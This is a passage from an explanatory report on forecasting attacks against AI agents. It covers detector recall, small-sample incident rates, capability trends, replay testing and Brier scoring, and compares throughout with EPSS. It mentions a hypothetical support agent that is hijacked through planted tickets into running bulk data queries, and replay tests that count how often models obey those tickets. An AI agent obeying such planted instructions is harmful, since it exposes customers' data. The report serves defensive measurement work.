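The company can correct for this by dividing each count by the detector's recall, which it measures with staged attacks. This gives 1,000 attacks for both years. But the correction depends on an accurate estimate of recall. If the new detector caught 20 of 40 staged attacks, its true recall could be anywhere from 34% to 66%, and the 500 detections could represent between about 760 and 1,480 attacks. The staged attacks also have to resemble the real ones.

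Another option is to keep a copy of the old detector and run it on the later year's traces. If it still finds about 200 attacks, the rise probably came from the upgrade. This doesn't work if attackers have changed their wording to avoid the old detector, because it would then find fewer attacks even if the actual number was the same.

EPSS's outcome data has the same problem. Sensors recorded activity against almost 8,000 flaws in December 2022, and the figure had risen to about 12,000 a month by the release of version 4. Some of that 50% increase is probably because version 4 also began counting evidence from malware and from software on individual computers.

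### What a few incidents can show

Suppose the company confirms four serious incidents in a year. If incidents happen independently and at a constant rate, the 95% interval for that rate is about 1.1 to 10.2 a year. At 1.1 a year, the chance of four or more incidents would be only 2.5%, and at 10.2 the chance of four or fewer would also be 2.5%. The company therefore can't tell whether it should expect one incident next year or ten.

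A rise from four incidents one year to eight the next does not show that the threat has doubled. Even at an unchanged rate, 12 incidents over two years would split at least this unevenly about 39% of the time.

Having no incidents is also weak evidence. If *n* independent trials produce none, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, because at that rate the chance of seeing none is

(1 − 3/*n*)ⁿ ≈ *e*⁻³ ≈ 5%

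For example, if analysts read 300 random sessions and find no hijacking, up to 1% of sessions could still be hijacked, which would be 10,000 a day. To show that the rate is below one in 100,000, they would have to read 300,000 sessions without finding a hijacking. At 15 minutes each, that would take 75,000 hours.

Both calculations need independent events, but attacks often come in groups. About 700 agents joined the July attack on Hugging Face, but someone estimating how often such attacks happen should count it as one event. Fifty hijackings that all come from one ticket should also count as one event.

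Companies can estimate the average rate of incidents much more precisely if they share data. If 200 companies each had four incidents, the combined 800 would give the average rate to within about 7%. That average might still be wrong for the support company, whose agent may have more access than most. The company could start from the shared average and adjust it as its own incidents accumulate.

### How new models make old rates stale

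An attack rate from last year describes last year's attackers and last year's agents. The models behind both have changed since then.

In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the length of software task models can complete 80% of the time in METR's tests doubles every 4.2 months, or grows about sevenfold in a year. Length here means the hours a skilled person would need for the task. On the institute's own hacking tasks, recent models had done better than the earlier trend predicted.

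Suppose an attack on the support company takes eight hours of skilled work, and the models that attackers use can reliably do only one-hour tasks. Nobody uses a model for this attack, so the company's records show a rate of zero. After task length doubles three times, which takes about a year, the models can do the whole attack, but a forecast based on past incidents would still give a rate near zero. The trend in task length doesn't show that anyone will try the attack, because attackers may lack access to the newest models or have easier targets.

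The number of known flaws may be changing too. Epoch AI's *Data on cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) counted 12,087 new CVEs in the first three weeks of November 2026, compared with 25,068 in all of 2022. The counts don't show how many of these flaws AI found or how many will be exploited.

A forecaster can give recent incidents more weight. With a half-life of four months, an incident from a year ago would count one-eighth as much as one from today. This keeps the estimate current but bases it on even fewer events. The trade-off is less of a problem for EPSS, since Jacobs and colleagues found little difference between training on six months and on three years of data, and version 3 lost accuracy only slowly over the next two years.

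Forecasting attempts and successes separately is probably better. The company can estimate attempts from recent telemetry, and remeasure how often staged attempts succeed each time it changes the model. It could also account for attackers' abilities, for example by raising the forecast for an attack route when a widely available model first completes that kind of attack in a test. Nobody yet has the outcome data to say how large the increase should be.

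### The tools

The company first needs a live inventory of its models, agents, tools and permissions, with the date of every change. Without one, it can't tell how many agents had database access in March, so it can't calculate a rate for that month. The company can also use the inventory to rule out irrelevant forecasts. Empirical Security advises customers to set a flaw's probability to zero when they are certain they don't have the affected software.

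Companies can combine their incident counts only if they use the same names for techniques. ATLAS is the obvious choice, but it now changes every month, so each record should include the ATLAS version. For forecasting, the company should also group techniques into a few broad routes, because five incidents spread over 170 techniques would leave nearly every technique with a count of zero. Version 4 of EPSS introduced a similar grouping, which sorts types of software flaw into 22 categories.

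A feature store is a database of the forecast's inputs as they stood on each date. Suppose an analyst discovers on 20 July that a ticket from 3 June was malicious. If she overwrites the June record, a later test of the 10 June forecast will include a fact that nobody knew on 10 June, and the forecast will look better than it was. Empirical Security avoids this in its commercial model by saving a snapshot at midnight UTC every day and never overwriting old data.

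The date of each input matters because its value can change quickly. Martinuz and Ceravolo describe a flaw that EPSS scored at 0.035 a week after publication and at 0.638 by day 30. CISA listed it as exploited about two months after that. A test that used the day-30 score for a decision made in the first week would overstate EPSS's performance, because that score wasn't available yet.

A replay environment is a copy of the agent that works on fake customer records and recorded tool results. Engineers can use it to test a new model against every past attack before customers use the model. If the old model obeyed the instructions in 30 of 100 planted tickets and the new one obeys 5, the company can lower its estimate of how often attacks through tickets succeed. The new model may take a step that the old one never took, for which there is no recorded result, so the environment also needs working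 imitations of the main tools.

Staged attacks in this environment provide labels (outcomes a model can learn from). *FORGE* proposes the same approach for ordinary software flaws. The company should store these labels separately from those of real attacks, because a model trained on both might learn which attacks the company's own testers prefer.

Finally, the company needs a forecast log. Each forecast goes in before the period begins, and nobody can edit it afterwards.

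| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Question | Will a ticket make the agent attempt a bulk query in December? |
| Forecast | 10% |
| Simple baseline | 20%, last year's monthly rate |
| Time of entry | 30 November, 18:00 UTC |
| Inputs | Feature-store snapshot of 30 November |
| Rule for "yes" | An analyst confirms an attempt by 31 January |
| Detector | Version 7, 60% recall in staged attacks |
| Outcome | To be added on 1 February |

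The rule for counting a forecast as "yes" has to be precise, because otherwise people will argue about whether the forecast was right once they know what happened. The entry for the detector lets the company check whether a run of wrong forecasts coincided with a change in what the detector could detect.

### Scoring a forecast

Forecasts are calibrated if events happen as often as predicted. An attack should have occurred in about one in ten of the months for which the company forecast a 10% chance.

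The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better. Suppose the company makes ten monthly forecasts and an attack happens in two of those months. The table compares its forecasts with a baseline forecast of 20% every month.

| Forecast | Months | Months with an attack | Squared errors, forecast | Squared errors, baseline |
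|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| 10% | 8 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Total | 10 | 2 | 1.40 | 1.60 |

In the first row, for example, the forecast's squared errors add up to (0.6 − 1)² + (0.6 − 0)² = 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. Dividing the totals by ten gives Brier scores of 0.14 for the company and 0.16 for the baseline, so the company's forecasts were slightly better.

Ten forecasts are too few to be conclusive, though. If the attack in the first row hadn't happened, the company's forecasting model would have scored 0.16 and the baseline a better 0.10.

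A Brier score needs a baseline, especially for rare events. If attacks occur in 1% of cases, always forecasting zero gives a score of 0.01, which looks almost perfect. Jacobs and colleagues reported a score of 0.0162 for version 3 of EPSS and called it very low. In the month tested, attackers tried to exploit almost 8,000 of 192,035 flaws, or about 4.2%, so a constant forecast of 4.2% would have scored about 0.040. The EPSS score was roughly 59% lower, which is a good result and more informative than the raw score.

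A complicated forecasting model is worth maintaining only if it beats simple baselines. The support company should first compare its forecasts with last year's rate, and then with the assumption that last month's events will repeat. For ranking attack routes, the baseline could be a list sorted by the number of confirmed attempts in the last quarter.

The company also has to check how acting on a forecast changes the outcome. If it forecasts a 60% chance of theft through tickets and then blocks bulk queries, there may be no theft, which makes even a correct forecast look wrong. Forecasting attempted thefts rather than successful ones avoids most of this problem, because blocking a query doesn't stop anyone from attempting it. Attackers may still adapt over time. Jacobs and colleagues say attackers might switch to flaws with low EPSS scores, or post fake exploit code to distort the scores,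 though the researchers knew of no case of either.

### Whether anyone has forecast attacks on AI systems

As of November 2026, nobody appears to have scored a published forecast of attacks on AI systems against later events. SaferAI's models estimate the damage from attackers who use AI, rather than from attacks on AI systems, and nobody has compared the estimates with real losses. MITRE's maturity grades aren't forecasts either.

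Some products do make real predictions about ordinary software. Empirical Security sells a model with 2,823 inputs that estimates each CVE's probability of being exploited within 30 days. The company says it tested the model on later data and checked its calibration, but it ran these tests itself, on its own telemetry. Like EPSS, the model covers only listed flaws, so it can't forecast the hijacking of an AI system through a support ticket.

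Other products sold as predictive may only score activity already under way. A monitor that gives a session a risk of 87 out of 100 is a detector. The 87 isn't a probability unless about 87% of such sessions turn out to be attacks. Before paying for prediction, the support company could ask the vendor which event the product forecasts, over what period, and who decides whether the event happened. It could then ask for last year's forecasts, with the date the vendor made each one, and score them against last year's rate.
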